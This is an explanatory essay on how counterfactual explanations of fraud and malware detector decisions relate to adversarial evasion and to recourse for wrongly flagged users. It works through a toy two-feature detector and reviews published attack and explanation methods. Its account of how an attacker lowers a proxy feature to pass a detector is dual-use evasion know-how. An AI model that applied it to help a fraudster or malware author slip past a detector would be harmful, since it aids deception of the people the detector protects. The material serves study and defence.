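# Counterfactual explanations as evasion recipes: malware and fraud detectors, gaming, and recourse for flagged users

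## What do a counterfactual explanation, an adversarial example and recourse mean for a detector?

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change in the facts that would have reversed it. For a fraud detector, a program that flags suspicious payment accounts, the explanation takes the form "had this feature been lower, you would not have been flagged". It tells an innocent account holder why the bank froze her account and what to change to get it back, and she can check whether the bank recorded the feature correctly. A fraudster can use the same explanation to learn which feature to lower before the next attempt.

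Computer scientists have mostly studied these two readers separately. Researchers who study explanation and recourse (a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable decision through their own actions) have had in mind people such as refused loan applicants. Research on evasion (getting an item that is still malicious past a detector) began with spammers. Both groups of researchers came to search for small changes to an input that reverse a verdict. Both kinds of research apply to malware and fraud detection, where the same detector flags guilty people and many innocent ones.

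### From an item to a verdict

A detector classifies items, such as programs, documents, payments or accounts, as malicious or benign. Software first turns each item into a list of numbers, called features. The detector combines the features into one score and flags the item when the score passes a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, worked with detectors for malicious PDF files, where the features were counts of about 100 keywords in each file. They used separate symbols for the label the classifier assigns and the item's true label.

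A false positive is a benign item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a malicious item that it lets through. The operator sets the detector's threshold, and a stricter one catches more fraud but also flags more innocent people. Biggio and colleagues tested their detectors at a threshold that flagged 0.5% of benign files. Even at that rate, most alarms can be false if fraud is rare. Suppose that 1,000 accounts in a million are fraudulent, and that a detector with this false-positive rate catches them all. It also flags 4,995 of the 999,000 innocent accounts, so about five in every six flagged accounts are innocent.

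### An invented detector

A made-up detector with two features is enough to work through the arguments by hand. It gives each account the score

f = 3a + 4b − 15

and flags the account when f is above 0. Feature a measures the conduct that makes an account fraudulent, and an account is truly fraudulent when a is 2 or more. Feature b counts the new devices from which someone has logged in. It is a proxy feature, meaning one that correlates with wrongdoing but is not itself wrongdoing and does not cause it. Thieves tend to log in to stolen accounts from their own phones, and so do honest customers who have bought new ones.

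| Account | a | b | Score | Verdict | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 9 + 16 − 15 = 10 | flagged | fraudulent |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 + 20 − 15 = 8 | flagged | innocent |

Account B is a false positive. It might belong to a family that has just replaced its phones and laptops. Devices account for 20 of its 23 points before the subtraction. On a graph of b against a, the vertical line a = 2 separates honest from fraudulent accounts, while the detector's boundary is the sloping line 3a + 4b = 15. The detector misclassifies accounts that fall between the two lines. An account at (4, 0), for instance, is fraudulent but scores −3 and passes. A designer who knew the true rule would drop b, but real designers fit a detector to past cases, which puts weight on whatever went along with fraud in those cases.

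### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain automated decisions, while lawyers were disputing whether European data protection law contains a right to an explanation. The closest forerunner they found in machine learning was David Martens and Foster Provost's method for explaining a classifier that was effectively a detector of adult web pages. The method looked for the words whose removal would stop the classifier from labelling a page as adult content.

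The standard example of a counterfactual explanation is a loan. The lender turned down an applicant with an income of £30,000 and would have accepted her at £45,000. In general, the explanation gives the values that certain variables had and other values that would have produced a different score, with all remaining variables held constant. Ideally it changes the values as little as possible, so that it describes the "closest possible world" in which the verdict is different. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who judged "if S were the case, Q would be the case" by looking at the worlds most similar to the actual one. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, notes that Lewis saw the vague notion of similarity as the weak spot of his theory. Machine learning inherits this weakness, because someone has to choose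 how to measure the distance between two accounts, and a different choice can change which alternative is closest.

A counterfactual explanation describes only how the verdict depends on facts outside the model, not how the model works internally. A lay person can therefore use it, even when the model is a network with millions of parameters. However, it does not guarantee that the model is right. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because that person is a Capricorn. He may indeed trust the same person less under another star sign, but star signs have no bearing on honesty. Similarly, a statement to the holder of account B about her new devices could accurately describe the detector, even though having new devices does not make someone a fraudster.

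Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help people understand a decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what they could change to get a better result from the current model. The holder of account B would understand that her devices counted against her. She might contest the verdict because the bank counted one phone twice, or because she thinks it unfair to hold new phones against a customer. Or she might stop logging in from some of her devices.

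An explanation can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their entrance exam scores, earlier grades and race. For the black students in their examples, the closest counterfactual that led to an average prediction included changing their race to white. That is good evidence for a complaint, but the students could not act on it. The paper recommends giving people several different counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on something the person cannot change.

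They knew that companies resist explanation partly for fear that people will game the system. Their proposal limits disclosure, because a counterfactual reveals little about the model beyond what someone needs to alter the decision. This is a reasonable answer to a lender who wants to protect a trade secret, but it does much less for the operator of a fraud detector, because the fraudster behind account A wants exactly that information.

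### Adversarial examples and evasion

An adversarial example is a nearby input that gets a different verdict from the classifier, and that verdict is wrong. Freiesleben uses a loan applicant to contrast it with a counterfactual explanation. From a counterfactual explanation, she might learn that she would have got the credit with a salary €5,000 higher and one fewer outstanding loan. An adversarial example might be the same application with two more pets than she owns, which the bank will probably never ask her to prove. She would then get the credit without any change in her circumstances. Researchers disagree about whether the wrong verdict makes an adversarial example a different kind of object from a counterfactual explanation or whether the two terms name the same object. For account A, an adversarial example is a nearby account where a is still 2 or more and the score is 0 or less.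 Evasion means getting a real account that fits this description past the detector.

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the study of such inputs to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to a spam message could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. Many papers date it to 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that barely visible changes to an image could make a deep neural network mislabel it, but Biggio and Roli call this date a misconception. Domingos (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, listed fraud detection and spam among the fields where an adversary manipulates the data to produce false negatives, so a classifier can deteriorate rapidly once it is in use. He wrote that the only remedy at the time was to rebuild the classifier by hand repeatedly.

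That early work assumed an attacker who knew the classifier completely. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped this assumption and asked how an attacker could learn enough about a classifier to defeat it. They found efficient methods for linear classifiers and tested them on real spam data. An attacker who lacks full knowledge of a classifier could learn more about it from any explanation the operator sends to a flagged user.

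Attacks on malware detectors came next. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that the most aggressive attack they could think of got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. In experiments from the same year, Biggio and colleagues followed the gradient of the detector's score, the direction in which small changes to the features move the score fastest. They let the attacker add content to a file but not remove any, and they capped the number of additions. A linear detector, which adds up weighted features as the invented one does, almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions. An attacker who did not know the trained detector and had only its verdicts on 100 sample files did only slightly worse. Neural networks resisted the plain version of the attack better, but they did much less well once the search also favoured files that resembled benign ones. Šrndić and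 Laskov later used the method themselves and found that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all, and that their first figure had been so low because the attack was weak.

The image research of 2014, by contrast, began as an attempt to explain a classifier, and it produced the best-known adversarial examples. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to interpret what deep networks had learned, so they searched for the smallest change to a picture that would alter its label. They expected the object or its background to change noticeably, but the changes they found were almost invisible.

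### Recourse

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, observed that machine learning had no formal study of recourse, and defined it as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model. The model stays as it is and the person's features change, as far as they can. Nobody can change their age, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and income can move both ways. For each person with an unfavourable verdict, their software solves the problem

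minimise cost(δ), subject to a favourable verdict on x + δ and to δ being a change that this person can make,

where x stands for the person's present features and δ for the change. A solution is the cheapest way out. The software can collect several ways out in a list that Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. In their hypothetical flipset for a refused borrower, one item is to go from five credit cards to three, and another is to cut a debt of $3,250 to $1,000. If the problem has no solution, the software has proved that the model offers this person no recourse. That can happen because of features that nobody can change, or because of the threshold: a person may have a way to reach a 50% cut-off and none to reach 80%. There are also people who have recourse only on paper, such as someone who would have to raise an income of $50,000 to $1 million.

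A person can therefore have a counterfactual explanation without having recourse. Ustun and colleagues point out that the method of Wachter and colleagues can return a change to a feature the person cannot alter, though some other change might still work. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) separates two questions a refused borrower might ask: why was I rejected, and what can I do to get the loan in the future? The first requires knowing only how the model's decision depends on its inputs, while the second also requires knowing how the inputs affect one another, because an action that changes one may change others. For example, someone who changes jobs for a higher salary also goes back to zero years with her employer, and a lender's model may count both salary and tenure. Karimi and colleagues reviewed more than fifty technical papers and found that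 the vast majority produced explanations rather than recommendations for action.

One of the definitions they collect is wider and covers the reversal of decisions "by algorithms and bureaucracies". Under that definition, the holder of account B has recourse if she can show her identity papers to a member of staff and get the account released without any change to a or b.

Ustun and colleagues show that a linear classifier gives everyone recourse if it uses only features that people can change and does not return the same verdict for all. This guarantee is good for a lender's customers, but it does not depend on the true label, so in a fraud detector it would cover the fraudster behind account A as well as the holder of account B. Ustun and colleagues also note that designers may want some features that people cannot change, because these can make a model more robust to manipulation. A detector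 built only from such features would be hard to evade, but account B would stay flagged until a person intervened.

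## Is a counterfactual explanation an adversarial example by definition?

Freiesleben writes the search for a small change that reverses a verdict as a single optimisation problem, common to the research on explanations and the research on attacks:

minimise d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y) over all possible inputs x′.

Here x is the flagged item, x′ is a candidate alternative, and d is the distance between them. The second term is a penalty that grows with the gap d′ between the detector's output f(x′) and the output y that the searcher wants, and λ sets its weight.

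Account A of the invented detector is at (3, 4) and has a score of 10. In this example, d is straight-line distance, and the penalty is λ times the gap between the score and 0. Moving the account by one unit lowers its score by at most 5 points, so it adds 1 to d and reduces the penalty by at most 5λ. If λ is below 0.2, any move adds more distance than it removes in penalty, and the solution is A's current position. If λ is above 0.2, the solution is the nearest point with a score of 0, where the detector no longer flags the account.

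The formula contains the detector's output but not the true label, so solving it does not show whether the new account is honest. Some researchers conclude that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are the same thing. Others think they differ in purpose or in the kind of data, and Freiesleben holds that they differ by definition. If they are the same, an operator who explains a flag always reveals a way to evade the detector, whereas some explanations may be safe to give if they differ.

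### The same object under two names

When Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, they conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why adversarial examples make poor explanations. Researchers who attack image classifiers mostly use distance measures that favour tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a person can take in only a few changes at a time. The altered images also seem to lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they do not describe a possible world in Lewis's sense.

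Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. They point out that Su and colleagues made a network mislabel most images by changing a single pixel in each. A change can therefore be sparse and plainly visible and still be adversarial. In reply to the point about impossible worlds, they note that people have fooled classifiers by printing altered images and photographing them with cheap cameras. An image that is unlikely to arise by chance can still occur because someone made it. This second reply is even stronger for malware and fraud, where attackers routinely make new items.

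Browne and Swift state the problem without a penalty term, as finding the x′ closest to x that the classifier puts in a chosen different class. They conclude that the two procedures are formally equivalent, and that a different distance changes the answer but not the nature of the method. They argue that the result reads as an explanation in one setting and as a baffling malfunction in another because the features differ in meaning. Income and body-mass index mean something to the person who receives the explanation, but nobody learns anything from hearing that a classifier labeled an image a building because one pixel was rather red. Their example of a better explanation is that the classifier would have labeled the image a car if a part of the network that responds to hubcaps had been more active. They admit that the example is contrived, because researchers had found few parts of networks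 with such a clear meaning.

Later work on images also supports the view that the data matter. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, note that the standard gradient-based search for image counterfactuals tends to return adversarial examples with imperceptible changes. Their method searches a compressed representation of the image instead of its pixels. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) also treats the result as the key difference, because attacks on undefended models often produce imperceptible noise, while an explanation needs a meaningful change.

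This view does not help the operator of a fraud detector much, because the number of new devices on an account is as meaningful to a thief as to an honest customer.

### Different aims

Other researchers distinguish the two by purpose. Verma and colleagues argued in 2020 that the terms are not interchangeable, because attackers want changes that nobody notices while explainers want changes that are few, realistic and feasible. Grath and colleagues contrasted an explanation, which draws attention to the change, with an attack, which hides the change and merely flips the decision. *Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025) distinguishes adversarial examples, crafted to jeopardise a model, from counterfactual examples, generated to understand it.

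Freiesleben objects that a definition should not depend on intent. A person may ask for a counterfactual explanation to deceive the system, and an attacker may want realistic changes because they attract less notice. If purpose decided the matter, the same pair of numbers in a bank's letter to the fraudster behind account A would be an explanation when the bank sent it and an adversarial example when he received it.

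### Misclassification and closeness

Freiesleben proposes two criteria that do not refer to anyone's purpose. Write v(x) for the detector's verdict on x, and let ε be a positive number that says how near counts as near. His definitions are then:

- x′ is an *alternative* to x if v(x′) ≠ v(x). It is an *ε-alternative* if, in addition, d(x′, x) < ε.
- x′ is a *counterfactual* to x if d(x′, x) is as small as it can be, subject to v(x′) ≠ v(x).
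- x′ is *misclassified* if v(x′) differs from the true label of x′.
- x′ is an *adversarial* to x if it is an ε-alternative to x and misclassified.

The true label in these definitions is the new item's label. The definitions do not depend on whether the detector was right about the original item.

A counterfactual is not an adversarial example by definition, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben illustrates this with an imagined perfect classifier, which gives the true label to every input that has one. Given a handwritten 3, a search for the closest image that the classifier labels differently returns a 9 that looks much like the 3. The 9 is a counterfactual, but it is not an adversarial example because its label is correct. The perfect classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. In the invented example,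 a perfect detector would flag an account exactly when *a* is 2 or more. Account A would still have a counterfactual, with *a* just under 2 and the same four new devices, but the fraudster could reach it only by cutting back the fraud.

This refutes the claim that the two always coincide, but it leaves open how often they coincide for real detectors, all of which make mistakes. Browne and Swift could also reply that they were classifying the search itself, which runs the same way on a perfect classifier as on any other, whereas Freiesleben classifies its results. An operator deciding whether to send out an explanation needs to know about the result.

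Freiesleben suggests that many researchers overlooked misclassification because the search on images mostly returns misclassified inputs anyway. Training images occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the different classes are far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently therefore probably lies in a region without training images, where its labels are unreliable. He thinks the search returns correctly classified inputs more often in tables of customer data. Models tend to extrapolate better there, the variables depend on one another in simpler ways, and researchers prefer distance measures that favor changing only a few variables, which often leaves those dependencies intact.

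He regards closeness as the less essential criterion. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example may lie anywhere within ε of it. An explanation that is close but not the closest can mislead. Suppose a lender rejects a woman's application. The closest accepted application differs from hers only in having a higher salary, and another accepted application has that same salary but also lists her as a man. If gender has no effect on the decision, showing her the second application would give her the false impression that it does. Attackers have no such reason to insist on the closest input, and may even prefer one further beyond the decision boundary, because such inputs are more likely to fool other models trained for the same task.

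Under these definitions, some counterfactuals are not adversarial examples because the model classifies them correctly, and some adversarial examples are not counterfactuals because they are not as close as possible to the original input.

### Two answers for account A

Under straight-line distance, the closest point to account A on the detector's boundary is (1.8, 2.4). The score there is 5.4 + 9.6 − 15 = 0, so the account passes. It is also no longer fraudulent, because a is now below 2. A fraudster who followed this explanation would give up some of the fraudulent conduct and some of the new devices, and the detector would be right to clear the account.

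Suppose instead that the operator wants to change only one feature, because short explanations are easier to follow. Lowering a is not enough, since the account still scores 1 at a = 0 and the conduct that a measures cannot be negative. Lowering b from 4 to 1.5 gives a score of 9 + 6 − 15 = 0, so the account passes. But a is still 3, so the account at (3, 1.5) is just as fraudulent as before, and the change is an evasion.

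| New account | Straight-line distance from A | Sum of the changes | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.8, 2.4) | 2 | 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 | innocent |
| (3, 1.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | fraudulent |

Each of these accounts is the closest one that passes under its own distance measure. Both rows have the same detector, flagged account and definition of fraud, so only the distance measure determines whether the search returns advice or evasion.

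The result also contradicts the usual expectation that sparse changes produce explanations and diffuse ones produce attacks. For readable explanations, Wachter and colleagues recommended measuring distance as the sum of the sizes of the changes, each divided by how widely the feature varies in the data. If a and b vary equally, this distance returns the evasion, while the straight-line distance, which they thought less suitable, returns the honest account. The scaling also matters, because if a varied twice as widely as b, changes to a would count half as much and the recommended distance would return (0, 3.75), which is innocent.

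An account can't have one and a half new devices. If both features must be whole numbers, the closest accounts to A that pass are (2, 2) and (1, 3), both at a straight-line distance of √5, or about 2.24. The account at (2, 2) is still fraudulent, but the one at (1, 3) is not. Freiesleben's definition allows several equally close counterfactuals, so even with a single distance measure, whether the operator sends out advice or an evasion here depends on the software or on chance.

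The point at (1.8, 2.4) is also less reassuring than it looks. An account at (2, 2.25) scores 0 too but is still fraudulent, and it is only about 1% farther from A (2.02 instead of 2). An attacker who doesn't need the closest point that scores 0 can use this one.

### Stricter and looser definitions

Counterfactual explanations can be defined to exclude evasions. Aditya Kuppa and Nhien-An Le-Khac, who study attacks on explanation methods in cybersecurity, drew a diagram with two boundaries, one for human judgement and one for the model, and placed counterfactuals outside both. On this definition, an item counts as a counterfactual only if both a person and the detector would put it in the other class. The account at (1.8, 2.4) qualifies, but the account at (3, 1.5) does not, because anyone who knew the facts would still call it fraudulent.

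Under the stricter definition, nothing can be both a counterfactual and an evasion. "With 2.5 fewer new devices you would have passed" correctly describes how the detector treats account A and exposes a flaw that a developer would want to know about, but it no longer counts as a counterfactual explanation. The stricter definition also doesn't make the software any safer by itself, because existing software searches for the model's boundary, which it can probe, and has no access to the human one. An operator who adopts this definition can say whether the letter contained a counterfactual explanation or an evasion only after someone has investigated the account.

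*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser test based on the size of the change. The paper describes a way to train classifiers so that their counterfactuals are realistic and feasible. During training, the software searches for counterfactuals step by step and also keeps an intermediate result, which it treats as an adversarial example if no single feature has moved by more than ε. The paper acknowledges that this departs from Freiesleben's criterion of misclassification. It also summarises him as saying that adversarial examples are the subset of counterfactuals that are misclassified. That summary omits his second criterion, under which an adversarial example need not be as close as possible to the original input.

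The size of a change is a sensible substitute for the true label when the items are pictures, but not in the invented example. If no pixel has changed enough for anyone to see, a picture of a 3 still shows a 3, so a new verdict must be wrong. But an account that moves from a = 2.05 to a = 1.95 has barely changed, and it has gone from fraudulent to innocent. Account A can lose all four of its new devices, a large change, and still be fraudulent.

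For training a classifier, the looser test seems to do no harm. Altmeyer and colleagues tried their method on nine datasets, including two about credit, and report that it consistently made the classifiers more robust to attack. *ATEX-CF* (2026) borrows in the other direction and treats the dispute over definitions as even less of an obstacle. It cites Freiesleben on the goal that the two searches share, then uses an attack strategy to generate explanations for graph neural networks, which classify data from networks of linked items. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular algorithms for the two are equivalent. None of this contradicts a definition based on the true label, because two algorithms can return the same account without anyone having checked whether it is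 fraudulent.

### When the true label is in dispute

If an adversarial example must be misclassified, the definition is only as clear as the input's true label. Freiesleben notes that this label often comes from human experts, and that some inputs have no true label because the experts disagree or the input is too unrealistic to judge. Such an input cannot be misclassified, so it cannot be an adversarial example, but it can still be a counterfactual because that definition depends only on the model's output and the distance from the original input.

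Security companies face disputed labels when software is unwanted but lawful. For example, a browser toolbar might install itself along with another program and fill the screen with advertisements, after the user has agreed to this in a licence that few people read. One analyst calls the toolbar malicious and another calls it a nuisance. A detector flags it, and its maker changes it just enough to pass. Under the first analyst's label, the new version is an adversarial example that evades the detector. Under the second analyst's label, the detector was wrong about the old version and is right about the new one. The analysts can disagree about the label even if they agree on everything the program does and on all the detector's input values.

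Browne and Swift argue that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the decision creates the social fact, so there is no independent truth for it to match. By contrast, a prediction that a picture shows a tennis ball is true or false whatever the classifier outputs. Account fraud mostly has an independent truth too, because someone either took the money or didn't. But a company can also forbid "unwanted software" or "suspicious activity" and define those terms as whatever its detector flags. Such a detector has no false positives by definition, so a flagged user has no error to complain of. It also has no adversarial examples, however blatantly people work around it.

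Few operators would accept that conclusion, and they can avoid it by naming a standard outside the detector, such as a written policy that a panel of analysts applies. "Evasion" then has a definite meaning relative to that policy. People who reject the policy will still disagree about which changes count as evasion, and no definition of adversarial examples can settle that disagreement.

### Account B and the four cases

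Account B, at (1, 5) with a score of 8, is innocent. The smallest change to a single feature takes b from 5 to 3, where the score is 3 + 12 − 15 = 0. The account at (1, 3) passes, which is correct because a is still 1. Straight-line distance gives a different point, (0.04, 3.72), but an account there is also innocent, so the choice of distance does not matter for account B.

The single-feature result for B holds for false positives in general. If the flagged item is benign and the change does not alter its true label, the new item is also benign, so the detector is correct to clear it. Because the new item is not misclassified, it cannot be adversarial, however small the change or irrelevant the feature. The holder of account B can stop logging in from two of her new devices solely to avoid being flagged, and by Freiesleben's definition she has still not produced an adversarial example.

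When a change clears a flagged item, the outcome depends on what the item really was and whether the change altered that.

| | The change leaves the true label as it was | The change alters the true label |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged item is malicious** | The detector clears a malicious item: an adversarial example. A moves to (3, 1.5). | The detector clears an item that has become benign: a correct verdict. A moves to (1.8, 2.4). |
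| **Flagged item is benign** | The detector clears an item that was benign all along: a correct verdict in place of a false positive. B moves to (1, 3). | The detector clears an item that has become malicious: an adversarial example. B moves to (2, 2.25). |

The definitions allow the last case, odd as it is for an innocent customer to take up fraud and use fewer new devices at the same time. The point (2, 2.25) lies 2.93 from B, so it is an adversarial example for any ε above 2.93. It is not a counterfactual for B, because closer accounts also pass. In the invented detector, the closest passing account never has a higher a than the flagged one, so an operator who sends only counterfactuals will not send this case.

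An operator may be able to work out the values in the column. For example, an operator who knows that new devices do not make an account fraudulent also knows that changing b alone does not change the true label. This knowledge is causal, and a detector fitted to past cases does not supply it.

The row is harder to determine, because an operator who knew which flagged accounts were innocent would clear them. The software that computes the explanations receives the account's features, the detector and a distance, so it handles accounts A and B in the same way. The holder of A would learn that she would have passed with 2.5 fewer new devices, and the holder of B with 2 fewer. If about five in six flagged customers are innocent, as in the earlier calculation, and the bank sends every flagged customer such a letter, about five in six recipients will be innocent customers who learn how to undo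 a mistake, and the rest will be fraudsters who learn how to continue without being flagged.

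## Do the algorithms for the two return the same answer?

Researchers can run counterfactual explanation methods and adversarial attacks on the same flagged item and compare the results, even if they disagree about whether a counterfactual explanation is an adversarial example by definition. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared two explanation methods with three attacks, first with algebra and then on data about earners, defendants and borrowers. They sorted published methods by how they search and compared explanation methods with attacks that search the same way.

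### Five methods

Three of the methods follow the gradient of the detector's score.

- **Wachter and colleagues' explanation method** minimises the squared gap between the item's score and a target score, plus λ times the distance moved. The software repeats the search with other values of λ until the score reaches the target.
- **Carlini and Wagner's attack** also penalises distance, but its second penalty, weighted by a constant c, drops to zero as soon as the verdict changes. The attack keeps every feature within its permitted range.
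- **DeepFool**, an attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, treats the score as linear around the current item and steps straight to the point where that linear score would be zero. If the verdict is still the same there, it repeats the calculation from the new point.

The other two methods search only among realistic items.

- **C-CHVAE**, an explanation method, uses one neural network to compress each record into a short code and another to rebuild a record from a code. It looks for the smallest change to the code that makes the rebuilt record pass, and it can hold protected features fixed.
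- **The natural adversarial attack** of Zhao and colleagues looks for the nearest code whose rebuilt item gets a different verdict. Its rebuilding network learns by competing against a second network that separates generated items from real ones.

### The linear case

Suppose the score is linear, f(x) = w·x + b₀, where w is the list of weights and |w|² is the sum of their squares. Let s be the target score and m = s − f(x) the gap that the change δ has to close. With squared straight-line distance, Wachter's method minimises

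(w·δ − m)² + λ|δ|².

Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without affecting the score, so the best change has the form δ = t·w for some number t. Substituting this and setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives t(λ + |w|²) = m, so the change is

δ = m·w / (λ + |w|²).

For account A of the invented detector, w is (3, 4), |w|² is 25, and m is −10 because the score has to fall from 10 to 0.

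| λ | New account | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | (2.4, 3.2) | 5 |
| 1 | (1.85, 2.46) | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | (1.80, 2.40) | 0.004 |
| limit as λ goes to 0 | (1.8, 2.4) | 0 |

Here λ multiplies the distance, while in Freiesleben's formula it multiplied the other term, so a small λ here has the effect of a large one there. The new score is 10λ/(λ + 25), which is above 0 for every positive λ, so the account passes only in the limit as λ approaches 0. Software can avoid this by setting the target slightly past the boundary. With a target of −1, account A passes for any λ up to 2.5.

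DeepFool's step is −f(x)·w/|w|². For account A, the step is −0.4 times (3, 4), which leads to (1.8, 2.4), the same point that Wachter's method reaches in the limit. If the explanation software uses a target s other than 0, the two points are |s|/|w| apart, or 0.2 for a target of −1.

Carlini and Wagner's attack moves the account by −c·w while the account is still flagged. Pawelczyk and colleagues set c to the size of the gap divided by |w|², which is 0.4 here, and the result is again (1.8, 2.4). On this detector any larger c leads to the same point, because the penalty is zero beyond the boundary and nothing pulls the account further. With a smaller c, the account stops before the boundary, and at c = 0.2 its score is still 5.

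With a linear score, straight-line distance and suitable settings, the explanation software and both attacks return the same account. That account is innocent, so DeepFool's output would be honest advice here, even though DeepFool is an attack.

The agreement also depends on both methods using the same distance. Wachter and colleagues recommended dividing each feature's change by that feature's spread and adding up the results. If a and b vary equally, the explanation method with this distance returns the evasion at (3, 1.5), while DeepFool still returns the honest account. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that their algebra can account for the division by spread. But it can't account for replacing squared distance with a plain sum, because the best change then no longer points along w. An attacker who used the same sum would also get (3, 1.5).

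### An error in the preprint

The preprint of the paper states a different condition for the two to coincide. When Pawelczyk and colleagues inverted a matrix in the proof, using a standard identity called the Sherman–Morrison formula, they left out a factor of 1/λ and got

δ = m·λ·w / (λ + |w|²).

This formula can't be right, because its step shrinks to zero as λ goes to 0, whereas a weaker penalty on distance should allow a longer step. From it they derived an "optimal" setting at which the counterfactual exactly reaches the target, λ* = |w|²/(|w|² − 1). They remarked that λ* is negative when |w|² is below 1, which would mean rewarding distance.

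For account A, λ* is 25/24. Using this value in the correct formula moves the account to about (1.85, 2.46), where the score is 0.4 and the detector still flags it. The published version (AISTATS 2022) restores the missing factor, drops λ*, and states that the methods coincide as λ goes to 0, so the equivalence holds only in the limit.

### Bounds for other settings

Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved upper bounds on how far apart the results can be when the settings do not match exactly. They found no violations on real data, but this is weak evidence that the results are close, because the bounds can be very loose. For account A with λ = 1, Wachter's method and DeepFool return points 0.08 apart, while the bound is 48. With λ = 0.1, the points are 0.008 apart and the bound rises to 498. The bound allows for movement at right angles to w, which neither method makes, and this allowance grows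 as λ shrinks.

They also concluded that the results are more alike for items near the decision boundary. In the linear case this follows from the formulas, because for a given λ the distance between the two points is proportional to the gap m. They saw the same pattern in a test on 5,000 artificial data points, where Wachter's method and DeepFool returned identical results.

### Searching among realistic records

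C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack both look for the smallest change to an item's compressed representation that changes the verdict on the rebuilt item. One substitution shows that their objectives are identical if C-CHVAE has no protected features and both methods use the same networks for compressing and rebuilding.

Even then, the two methods may return different items, because both draw codes at random from a region around the original code and enlarge the region until a code works. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the results differ by at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the sizes of the regions where the two searches succeeded and L is the largest factor by which the rebuilding network can stretch a distance.

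The requirement that no feature be protected matters in practice because a lender would normally set C-CHVAE to keep an applicant's age fixed, and C-CHVAE then solves a narrower problem than the attack does.

### Results on three datasets

The experiments used three public datasets. For Adult, the models predict whether each of 48,842 people earns more than $50,000 a year. For COMPAS, they predict bail decisions for 10,000 criminal defendants. German Credit has 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset, Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a logistic regression, whose underlying score is linear, and a small neural network. The models were right about 84% of the time on Adult and COMPAS and about 72% on German Credit. The researchers then used all five methods to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones.

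The first of their two measures was the share of people for whom the explanation and the attack gave nearly the same record. They scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and counted a match if the typical difference per feature (the root mean square) was below a threshold of 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. By this measure, each explanation method agreed best with the attacks of its own family.

The second measure is a rank correlation. Each method ranks the features by how it changes them, and the measure compares the two rankings. A value of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

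| Data and model | Explanation and attack from the same family | Explanation and attack from different families |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.90–0.95 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92–0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88–0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93–1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92–0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
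| German Credit, neural network | 0.97–0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

An explanation found by following the gradient thus resembles a gradient attack more closely than an explanation from C-CHVAE does. The answer seems to depend more on how the software searches than on whether its designers meant it to explain or to attack.

On a logistic regression, the correlation between Wachter's method and the gradient attacks should in theory be exactly 1, because every step is a multiple of w. The measured values were between 0.88 and 0.95. The shortfall must come from the implementations, and one likely cause is the optimiser used for Wachter's method, which rescales the step for each feature separately. Part of the agreement between C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial attack was built in, because the researchers gave both the same compressing and rebuilding networks to make the comparison fair. An outside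 attacker would have to train their own.

The experiments also differ from malware and fraud detection, since none of the datasets contained malware or payments. The researchers let the software change every feature, including age, so some of the "recourse" in the comparison was impossible to carry out. The theory assumes that the score is roughly linear near the item, which is reasonable for many neural networks. But the score of a detector built from decision trees changes in jumps and has no useful gradient.

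The study also did not test whether any of the altered records was misclassified. That would have been hard, because nobody knows whether an applicant with a different income and debt would have repaid the loan. The results therefore show that explanation software and attack software often find the same changes to reverse a decision, but not how often a correctly flagged person could make those changes and escape the flag while still deserving it. Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are "tricking their own models". By Freiesleben's criterion, they are doing so only if the altered item would be misclassified.

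### Reasons for a verdict and ways to change it

An operator might hope to avoid the problem by giving reasons for a flag instead of counterfactuals. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2019), proved that a full set of reasons contains the same information as a full set of ways out. They describe the classifier in formal logic and define two objects:

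- An *explanation* of a verdict is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees the verdict, whatever the other features are.
- A *counterexample* is a minimal set of feature values that guarantees a different verdict.

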